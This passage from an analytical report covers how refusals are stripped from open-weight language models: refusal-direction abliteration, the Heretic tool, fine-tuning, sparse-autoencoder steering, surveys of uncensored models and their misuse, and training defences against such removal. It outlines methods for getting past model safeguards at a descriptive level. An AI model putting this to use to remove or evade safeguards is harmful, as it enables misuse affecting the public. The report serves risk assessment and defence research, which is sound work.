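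A filtered dictionary is less useful for studying harmful behaviour, which Goodfire acknowledged by offering researchers the full version. This arrangement does little to stop an outsider who has the model's weights and can use another method.

### Reasons given for publishing

McGrath and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that releasing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect "risks such as biorisks or persuasion". They reasoned that the underlying models did not seem capable enough. Their company promised to keep tracking these risks and to develop safety evaluations as its interpretability work grew.

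O'Brien and colleagues gave a different reason. They accepted that someone could use feature steering to amplify harmful behaviour, but argued that doing so required direct access to the weights and allowed nothing that fine-tuning didn't already allow. Arditi and colleagues had made a similar argument about the refusal direction.

Goodfire's reason depends on how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, so it weakens as models become more capable. A statement about Llama 3.3 70B in 2024 doesn't automatically apply to a dictionary for a stronger model released in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues' argument holds regardless of a model's capability, as long as fine-tuning remains at least as cheap and effective as steering. It would fail for a model that resisted fine-tuning but not steering.

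Korznikov and colleagues steered a model into harmful answers through Goodfire's hosted service, which gave users no access to the weights. Users could not fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction through the service, so steering may have let them do something that prompts alone did not. A company that offers steering as a service has reason to test for this, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for any steered model. If the model was open-weight, such as Llama 3.1 8B, users could have downloaded the weights and used a stronger method anyway.

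Korznikov and colleagues call the practical danger "immediate", which is hard to reconcile with their own results if the concern is deliberate misuse of open-weight models. It makes more sense for developers who might weaken safeguards by accident. Dictionaries have no demonstrated advantage over a refusal direction for deliberately removing safeguards, and dictionary-based methods do not appear in surveys of the uncensored models in circulation. A fair test would give one team a public dictionary and another only the weights, and have both search equally hard for a way to remove the same model's refusals.

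## Uncensored models in circulation and how they were made

Experiments can show which methods remove refusals, but not which ones people use. Most users of uncensored models probably didn't remove the refusals themselves but downloaded a copy that someone else had altered, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The makers of these copies often say how they altered them, so surveys of the site give some idea of how many were made with methods from interpretability research.

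### The 10a Labs survey

The most detailed recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It found 17,727 uploads dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company used GPT-5 to sort them, which rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets.

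In this count, an original is an upload whose maker deliberately changed a model's safety behaviour. A repackaged copy is usually the same model compressed to run on an ordinary computer. There were 2.4 copies per original on average, but one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies in total. The people who remove refusals are mostly not the people who repackage the models. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model, while three accounts produced 52% of all repackaged copies.

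These figures count uploads, not distinct models. If twenty people each remove the refusals from the same Qwen model and upload the result, the total rises by twenty originals, but users gain little beyond what the first upload gave them.

The survey's main weakness is that GPT-5 classified each upload once, and 10a Labs did not check its decisions against a person's or estimate its error rate. For 21% of the originals, the accompanying information did not indicate how the maker had removed the refusals, and for another 17% it indicated abliteration but not a particular tool. The survey also leaves out private copies and other hosting sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

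### The missing dictionaries

10a Labs describes three techniques: abliteration, fine-tuning and merging. Merging blends an uncensored model with another model, for example to improve its reasoning. None of the three techniques requires a sparse autoencoder.

Dictionaries are also absent from an earlier survey. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined 11,598 models on Hugging Face that they considered uncensored, using data up to July 2025. Two security professionals read the models' descriptions and worked out how their makers had produced 98% of them. They attributed 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging, 548 to abliteration and 8,647 to compressing a model that was already uncensored. (Some models fall into more than one group.)

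This absence is informative because makers could have used dictionaries. Llama and Gemma are among the model families they alter most often, and public dictionaries for some of those models have existed since 2024. If dictionaries had offered an easier or better way to remove refusals, some makers would probably have tried it and said so.

But both surveys could miss some uses. Someone who steers a model with a dictionary feature while it runs doesn't change the weights, so they have no altered model to upload. Someone who used a dictionary to find a direction and then edited it out of the weights might call the result "abliterated". Both surveys also end before Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in May 2026, so they don't cover its use. They are still good evidence that dictionaries were not a common way to make uncensored models before spring 2026.

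### Heretic and the rise in output

Software has had a much more visible effect. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals before November 2025 took a working knowledge of language model internals. People who used a refusal direction typically wrote Python code around TransformerLens, a general library for interpretability research. 10a Labs may overstate the difficulty, since Lin and colleagues found six abliteration scripts already circulating by July 2025. The makers of 180 models said they had used one of them.

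Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer, released Heretic, an open-source program that automates abliteration. Heretic applies the finding about refusal directions, but people can use it without understanding that finding, and it doesn't need a sparse autoencoder dictionary. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025. In November it found 132, or 55.5% of that month's original uncensored models, and in early 2026 the share was 54%.

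Total output also rose, from about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. If Heretic's share was 54% throughout the later period, the monthly figures divide as follows.

| Originals per month | Before Heretic | After Heretic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with Heretic | 0 | about 183 | +183 |
| Made by other means | about 89 | about 155 | +66 |
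| Total | about 89 | about 338 | +249 |

On these figures, about a quarter of the increase came from people who were not using Heretic. Output was probably rising anyway. The average of 89 a month covers almost two years, so if output grew during that time, the rate just before Heretic's release was higher than 89 and the jump was smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues found earlier growth, from 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, using a wider definition that includes compressed copies.

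Heretic also didn't add all 183 of the models that people made with it each month, because some of those people would have used another method. If a third of the models would have appeared anyway, Heretic added about 122 a month. If two-thirds would have, it added about 61. Nobody has measured this share, but there are signs that Heretic brought in new people. After its release, the number of makers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055, or roughly 90 new makers a month compared with 29 before. Heretic's users were also less likely to stop after one model. About 49% did, compared with 69% to 75% of the people who used fine-tuning.

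The calculation depends on knowing which models came from Heretic. Suppose the technique was unclear for 21% of recent originals, or about 71 a month, the same share as in the survey overall, and that Heretic produced all of them. Other methods would then account for only 84 a month, slightly fewer than before, and Heretic could explain the whole increase. That assumption is extreme, so other methods probably grew too, but the survey doesn't prove it.

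Even the full increase of 249 a month would be weak evidence of added danger, since many of the uploads may be versions of the same few models. It matters more whether each new model gets an uncensored version, and how soon. Heretic may have helped here, as one maker used it on 72 model families in 79 days. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, quotes Weidmann as saying that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. According to a summary of the same report by The Insider, a Russian news site, Financial Times journalists removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in less than ten minutes without specialised hardware.

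But fine-tuning is also fast. *Badllama 3* reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes, and a maker who has prepared a set of examples can reuse it on the next release. An experienced maker could therefore have had an uncensored Gemma 4 ready on release day using only fine-tuning. Heretic mainly reduced the skill required, so more people can now make uncensored models, and an uncensored version of a new model depends less on a specialist taking an interest.

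Interpretability researchers published a finding, and an independent developer turned it into Heretic, a tool that lets people with little skill make uncensored models. Withholding a particular refusal vector or sparse autoencoder would not have prevented this, because Heretic users need only the model and the program. Withholding the finding might have delayed the tool, but fine-tuning could be automated too. Lin and colleagues found 451 models whose makers named public tools that reduce the time and cost of training, and Hugging Face offers a service that trains models for its users.

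### Applications and distribution

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that included, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released, so these counts are not clear evidence that Heretic opened up uncensored models to a much wider public.

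10a Labs links the growth to easier distribution, particularly through Ollama, a popular program that downloads models from its own library and runs them on the user's computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, already popular before Heretic existed, powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's presence in Ollama's library.

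The timing fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because AI coding assistants were also making small applications much easier to write in 2025, and open-weight models were improving. Still, Heretic can't have caused growth that began before it existed. The 30% figure also suggests that developers mostly want a model that is easy to install and pay little attention to which of the thousands of uncensored models is newest.

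Repackaging also makes uncensored models hard to remove, because copies can stay online after the original is deleted. One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies of those models remained available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to other leading platforms.

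The three accounts that produce half of the copies look like a better target than a thousand scattered makers. Removing them would probably cause some disruption, but perhaps not for long, because their conversion is partly automated and other people could take it over. One of the three is also a general conversion project, and only 6% of its output is uncensored models.

### Five counts

Published estimates of the number of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mainly because they measure different things. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story carried by WXXI News, gives the number of abliterated models listed on Hugging Face. 10a Labs summarises another estimate, from 2025, by Sokhansanj.

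| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Original uncensored models made by any method | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 11,598 | Models without adequate safeguards, including compressed copies and some base models | March 2022 to July 2025 | Lin and colleagues |
| 8,608 | Uncensored models on Hugging Face | Published in September 2025 | Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs |
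| Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | May 2026 | WXXI News |
| Over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic, according to Weidmann | May 2026 | The Irish Times |

Lin and colleagues have the highest figure because they used the broadest definition. They started from 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored and trained a program to find others through their connections, such as a shared parent model or training dataset. Three-quarters of the models it found were compressed copies, which leaves about 2,950, fairly close to 10a Labs' number of originals. But some of those never had refusals to remove. The most downloaded of all is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without moderation mechanisms. Such a model may answer harmful requests, but it isn't evidence of how easily people can strip safeguards.

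The distinction also affects the download count. An average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, but roughly 50 million of these were for five base models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and four older models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families. The full total would therefore considerably overstate demand for uncensored derivatives.

Sokhansanj's 8,608 models probably include repackaged copies too, since 10a Labs found fewer than half as many originals over a longer period. NPR's figure of more than 6,000 listings, up from about 600 in 2024, covers only abliterated models. Lin and colleagues attributed 548 models to abliteration in mid-2025, but put compressed copies of abliterated models in a separate group.

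Weidmann's 3,500 and 10a Labs' 3,471 are close only by coincidence. If Heretic's share was 54% from November to early March, it accounts for only about 820 of the originals in the survey. At the same monthly rate, it would have reached about 1,280 by late May. Weidmann's figure probably includes some repackaged copies, unless output grew very quickly in the spring.

All five counts are compatible with a few thousand original uncensored models by spring 2026, plus a larger number of copies. Abliteration became the most common method during this time. It accounted for about 19% of the models Lin and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning, merging or abliteration. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre whose work NPR cites, found that by May 2026 abliterated models outnumbered those made by all other methods on Hugging Face.

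### Ready-made models as the baseline

A ready-made uncensored derivative is usually the best alternative to a published vector or dictionary for someone who can run a model but not alter one. It takes no more skill to run than the original model. Many are small enough to run on a laptop, since 41% of the uploads in the 10a Labs survey have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Uncensored derivatives exist for most models that people want to use, and more popular base models tend to have more of them. Alibaba's Qwen models are the clearest example. Qwen derivatives account for most of the uncensored models of Chinese origin, whose share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* looked for existing derivatives of ten base models and found them for all except OLMo-2-32B, a research model.

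These derivatives vary in quality. Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models for each method and gave every model 55 harmful requests. Software counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase, and GPT-4o rated how harmful they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How the maker removed the refusals | Replies without refusal, parent models | Replies without refusal, derivatives | Average harm rating of derivatives |
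|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% | 4.43 |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% | 4.32 |

The fine-tuned models refused less often than the abliterated ones, but they also started from more compliant parents, and both methods raised the compliance rate by about 56 percentage points. This comparison is rough because it includes only 12 models per method and the two groups had different parents. It does agree with the controlled experiments, in which the two methods produced similar levels of compliance. So if abliteration had never existed, fine-tuned models would probably have served most users about as well in this respect.

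Across the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested, 69% of replies contained no refusal, and Sokhansanj reports that uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Both figures are lower than the best results from fine-tuning in the laboratory, so a typical uncensored model could be improved on. But users can try several models or follow other people's recommendations, so these averages probably understate the baseline.

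A derivative may also differ from its parent in ways unrelated to refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with abliterated versions by the same maker. In a betting task, the abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both expressed less uncertainty in words when criticising their own reasoning, but the abliterated Gemma became less confident in its stated estimates while the abliterated Qwen became more confident. Someone using such a model as an agent may therefore get worse decisions along with fewer refusals. These side effects weaken the baseline a little, but a user who abliterated the same model at home might see them too.

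Some models, such as a company's specialised version of Llama, have no ready-made uncensored derivative. Anyone who wants to remove the safeguards from such a model has to do it themselves, by fine-tuning it or using a refusal direction. A steering vector or sparse autoencoder published for the original Llama may not work on the specialised version.

### Misuse and legitimate use

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group of applications, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

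Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals read through 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be malicious. Three were for sexual storytelling and 11 for role-play, mostly sexual. They considered most of the others benign. The gap between 6% and 25% doesn't show that the share quadrupled, because 10a Labs relied on an unchecked automatic classifier and its definition seems to be broader. Part of the gap may still reflect real change, since the 10a Labs data are more recent.

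Neither figure measures how much harm the applications cause. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark), or about seven each. Many probably have hardly any users besides their developers. A criminal who built an effective tool would also have good reason not to publish its code.

Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring actual use by identifying 52 websites that ran on at least one uncensored open model. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and had reportedly hosted role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse, although its rules prohibited them and it had begun to remove them. Of the 52 sites, 71% also offered ordinary models with safeguards, or closed models.

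On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models, out of about 16,000 collected. Twenty advertised applications. In the others, experienced users taught beginners to set up their own model instead of paying for a criminal service. This is evidence that some criminals want these models and help each other use them, though the number of listings is small.

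According to the NPR story, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a user on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person who wanted to make scam calls with AI. Alice, an AI security company that sells protection against this kind of misuse, found the second case. Both cases show an intention to do harm, but not that the model provided anything the person couldn't have found without it. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence.

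Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about the encouragement uncensored models give than the information they provide. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, and he fears that this could push an isolated person further. An uncensored model may therefore do harm even if its information is available elsewhere. Compliance rates do not measure this danger because they count reluctant and enthusiastic answers the same way.

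These models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers can test defences against attacks that an ordinary model would refuse to write, and Hunter says police could simulate terrorist attacks to prepare for them. Other users are annoyed when models refuse innocent requests. Weidmann compares an AI model to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask. No survey has measured how many people use uncensored models for each purpose, and one would be difficult to conduct because the models run privately on users' own computers.

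### Commercial services

Several companies now sell access to uncensored models, so customers don't need a powerful computer to run them. Venice.ai, for example, sells them alongside mainstream models from other companies. It commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, made with both fine-tuning and direction removal, and reports that the model refuses only 2.2% of the time. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of this model on Hugging Face. Venice.ai also sells a model made with Heretic. Because a single model can combine two methods, it isn't always possible to tell whether its lack of refusals comes from interpretability research or fine-tuning.

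Abliteration.ai, a more specialised service, opened in September 2026. It offers altered versions of open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Its co-founder says defenders need such models to keep up with attackers, but critics expect people to use them for harm. Customers can add their own moderation, but the company had not introduced robust identity checks at the time of the report. Some cybersecurity firms find the service valuable for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. t3n's *KI ohne Grenzen* (2026) notes that the service opened just as large AI companies were discussing stricter safeguards.

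Hosted services matter most for the largest open-weight models. Few people can run these models at home, so until recently hardware requirements limited who could misuse them. A hosted service removes that limit for anyone who can pay for access. But the company running the service can monitor and block users, as with a closed model, and regulators can act against a company more easily than they can restrict a downloadable file. Whether a service makes misuse easier or harder to control therefore depends on how it screens its customers.

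Reported downloads of models made with Heretic also rose sharply in 2026. Weidmann told the Financial Times in May that people had downloaded them 13 million times. He later put the number at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of an article by the German technology publisher heise. Both figures are his own and may not count the same models. Downloads also exceed the number of users, because one person can download several versions and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly.

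Weidmann, who led Heretic's development, died in November 2026, so the program may improve more slowly or need a new maintainer. But its code is public, and the models already made with it will continue to work. He had also been preparing for the possibility that Hugging Face and similar sites would take down abliterated models, and wanted people to still be able to get the tool if that happened.

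## Newer and hardened models: whether the comparison changes

Published steering vectors and sparse autoencoders add little for most people who want to remove safeguards, because fine-tuning is cheap and uncensored copies are easy to find. But if developers made their next models hard to fine-tune and hard to trick with prompts, a steering vector might be the easiest way left to stop those models refusing.

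Suppose a developer hardens a model so that it answers only 20% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 30% under the best prompt attack, but still answers 70% after someone removes its refusal direction (these figures are invented). Until an uncensored derivative exists, removing the direction has a marginal uplift of 40 percentage points over the prompt attack, though it might have none on an ordinary model. If the developer also blocks this method, the uplift disappears.

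Even in this case, most of the 40 points would come from the method rather than from a published vector. A vector or dictionary made before the hardening might not fit the hardened model, because further training changes the activations.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young tested whether refusals are getting harder to remove by comparing five pairs of models released 9 to 23 months apart. Young edited each model with three or four methods that remove one or more refusal directions, then gave it 972 harmful requests. Another model, WildGuard, classified which answers were refusals. The table shows how much more often the newer model in each pair refused, in percentage points.

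| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

The pairs show no uniform trend. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more often than the older one after editing, but by about the same margin as before. The newer Mistral model refused more often than the older one before editing, but not after. The OLMo pair was the only one whose models refused at nearly equal rates before editing and at very different rates after.

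Chance could explain several of these differences. Young ran each method only once on the four larger pairs. On the small Qwen pair, a second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. Young used those repeats to estimate the variation between runs in two ways, and only the OLMo increase exceeded both estimates.

The refusal rates also depend on an automatic judge, WildGuard, that nobody checked against human readers. WildGuard comes from the same developer as the OLMo models, which could bias it, but a second judge still found an increase of 32 points for the OLMo pair. The choice of requests mattered more for Gemma. The newer Gemma kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on Young's set of malicious-code requests, but about 7 points less on the public test sets.

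Young also gave each method only 100 attempts per model and allowed only a small change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts. A direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so a determined person could easily do more. Other people's uncensored versions of two of the newer models refused far fewer requests. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Neither of these versions changed in average ability by more than about a point. The refusals left in Young's models therefore mostly reflect these limits, even for the OLMo model that seemed most resistant.

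Young also tested a method that adjusts the weights without looking for a refusal direction. After this edit, refusal in the newer models ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher than in the older ones, and again each figure comes from a single run. Heretic, the most popular removal program, now uses this method by default. If the method becomes widely used, published refusal directions will matter even less to the people who make uncensored models.

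Young did not fine-tune the ten models, so the comparison doesn't show whether direction removal has become more or less effective relative to fine-tuning on newer releases.

### Training that keeps refusals working without the direction

Developers can try to harden a model against abliteration by simulating it during training. They remove the refusal direction from the model's activations and train the model to refuse harmful requests without relying on that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried this on three chat models in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), recalculating the direction as the models changed. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues used one fixed direction and removed it at random points in the network, which forces the model to rebuild its refusal partway through an answer. The table shows how often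 removing the direction produced harmful answers.

| Defence | Model | Original model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 0.0% |

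These are large gains, and in the first experiment they clearly come from simulating the attack. When Yu and colleagues trained the same models on the same examples without removing the direction, the attack still succeeded 44% to 70% of the time. Their defended models scored within 1 point of the originals on MMLU.

The two sets of figures aren't comparable, since the same undefended Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 53% of the time in one experiment and 92.5% in the other. Xie and colleagues also tested a variant of their method that recalculated the direction during training, as Yu's team had done, and the attack succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. This suggests that small differences in training can determine whether such a defence works, although the variant was not a replication of the earlier defence. Xie and colleagues' own method also lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a test of conversation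 quality from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10.

A simpler approach changes how the model words its refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short reason. These longer answers spread out the refusal signal, which is easy to isolate when refusals are brief and alike. After abliteration, the three models still refused between 91% and 97% of the time. Abliteration also made two of them somewhat less capable, lowering their MMLU scores by about 5 points.

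Other defences plant a false signal so that the attacker removes the wrong direction. According to Young's review, one of them reduced the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Another lets the attacker remove the refusals, but the model then gives mostly falsified answers to hazardous requests. That defence would appear to fail completely if it were judged by compliance rate, although the answers would be useless to the person who asked.

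Researchers usually test such defences on their own models against attacks of their own choosing. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, surveyed earlier defences against abliteration and found that none had been tested against more than one such attack. They argue that the protection is tied to one estimate of the refusal direction and may not carry over to another. Their own defence trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests similarly along that direction while still refusing the harmful ones. They compared it with six others on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. It had the best average combined score for safety and answer quality, though they too were testing their own defence.

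Neither Brugere and colleagues nor Xie's team tested their defences against fine-tuning, which both treat as a separate problem. Someone who finds that abliteration fails on such a model can still try to fine-tune it, which costs a few dollars or less for models of this size. A published refusal direction therefore probably has negative marginal uplift for a model defended only against abliteration.

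### Training meant to resist fine-tuning

Hardening a model against fine-tuning could make interpretability methods more important. To do this, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known method, TAR, and applied it to both refusals and dangerous knowledge. It describes TAR as the first method to withstand the tests its developers tried, and concludes that progress on tamper resistance is possible.

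*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later tests by two groups, which found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. It concludes from a wider set of studies that people can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. Each step adjusts the weights once, so several hundred steps is a small training job. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tamper-resistant training in general, and warns that claims of durability are misleading unless testers design their attacks for the model they are testing.

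Hossain and colleagues describe a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this field. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but each group chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. None of the five specially defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration succeeded 76% of the time on a model trained with TAR and 80% on one trained with a similar method, compared with 93% on an undefended model. Adding training that simulates abliteration lowered the rate to 55% for the TAR model, 64% for the similar one and 49% for the model with no other defense.

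This is close to the hypothetical case in which direction removal is the best route left, but fine-tuning would also have to fail, and so far it generally hasn't. If someone develops a defence that stops fine-tuning, other researchers should test it against direction removal and steering with dictionary features before anyone relies on it. The tests described here cover only direction removal, and nobody has reported using a public sparse autoencoder against a model hardened in this way.

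### Filtering the training data

All of these defences try to stop a model from using something it has learned. Developers can instead remove hazardous material from the training data. O'Brien and Casper's team tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, and in some versions a small model then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

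The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by further training after the main run could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other defences.

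O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think obtaining good data would be harder. The biology documents they used for the attack belong to a collection of training text and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

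Unlike the other defences, filtering leaves gaps in a model's knowledge that fine-tuning can fill but steering can't, because steering works only with what the model already represents. A model that never learned how to do something also has no refusal to remove on that point. Steering might become the best remaining route when a model merely resists fine-tuning, but not when filtering makes fine-tuning harder.

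Trained disturbances of the activations, which are related to steering, raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, but not when the models had to assess each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the disturbances helped the models guess from the list of options rather than recall the biology. This is the more likely explanation, though it is unconfirmed, and it would mean that the result does not contradict the point above.

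Filtered models can still use information they are given, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards can reduce this, but none of the defences in the study withstood the strongest combination of attacks. The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could read the same material directly, so the model might not add much. A capable model could add more, by explaining or combining what it finds. The test models were small, had no chat training and answered only short questions, so the study doesn't show how much a capable filtered model would help somebody with a search tool.

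Data filtering also suits only some subjects. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove most of it. But a model needs no rare facts to be rude or willing to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien's team tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. A filtered model might know little about dangerous viruses and still write a convincing scam message once its refusals were gone. For harms of that kind, refusal training is still the safeguard, and fine-tuning is still the alternative to compare with a steering vector or sparse autoencoder.

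Filtering also can't protect models that are already public, because it requires a new training run. Some leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

### The refusal direction as a defensive tool

Several of these defences exist because Arditi and colleagues published their finding about the refusal direction. Yu's and Xie's teams both computed the direction as that paper describes and built their training around it. Xie and colleagues present their method as an example of interpretability research improving safety. The people who used the finding were spread widely. Yu worked on the first defence during an internship at Meta, Xie's team is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the *INSEP* researchers work for the bank J.P. Morgan. If Arditi and colleagues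 had shared their result with only a few model developers, some of this work would probably have come later or not at all.

Some of the benefit is circular, since developers need protection against abliteration mainly because the method is public. But the finding also helped defend against attacks that don't use it. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of prompt attack shifted the activations of three models away from the refusal direction, and that restoring it disabled the attacks almost completely. This supports the earlier, much narrower evidence that prompt attacks and abliteration exploit the same weakness. Training against one therefore helps with the other. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of an attack in which another model writes and revises the prompts fell from 69.7% to 21.8%. This protection is most valuable for hosted models, whose users can't change the weights and have to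 rely on prompts.

The finding has been used much more widely to remove safeguards than to strengthen them. Abliteration has become the most common way to make uncensored models, while the defences have been tested mostly by their inventors, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Young mentions this type of training as one possible reason for a newer model to resist removal, but the comparison of releases didn't test that explanation. Timing also favours removal, because a developer has to choose a defence before release and an attacker can keep trying afterwards. However, abliteration mostly replaced fine-tuning, which was already cheap, whereas the defences against prompt attacks improved on several existing methods while using far less computation. The damage from publishing the finding therefore looks smaller than the popularity of abliteration suggests, and the benefit could grow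 if developers adopt the defences.

Developers gain little from a published vector, because they have to compute the direction for the model they are training.
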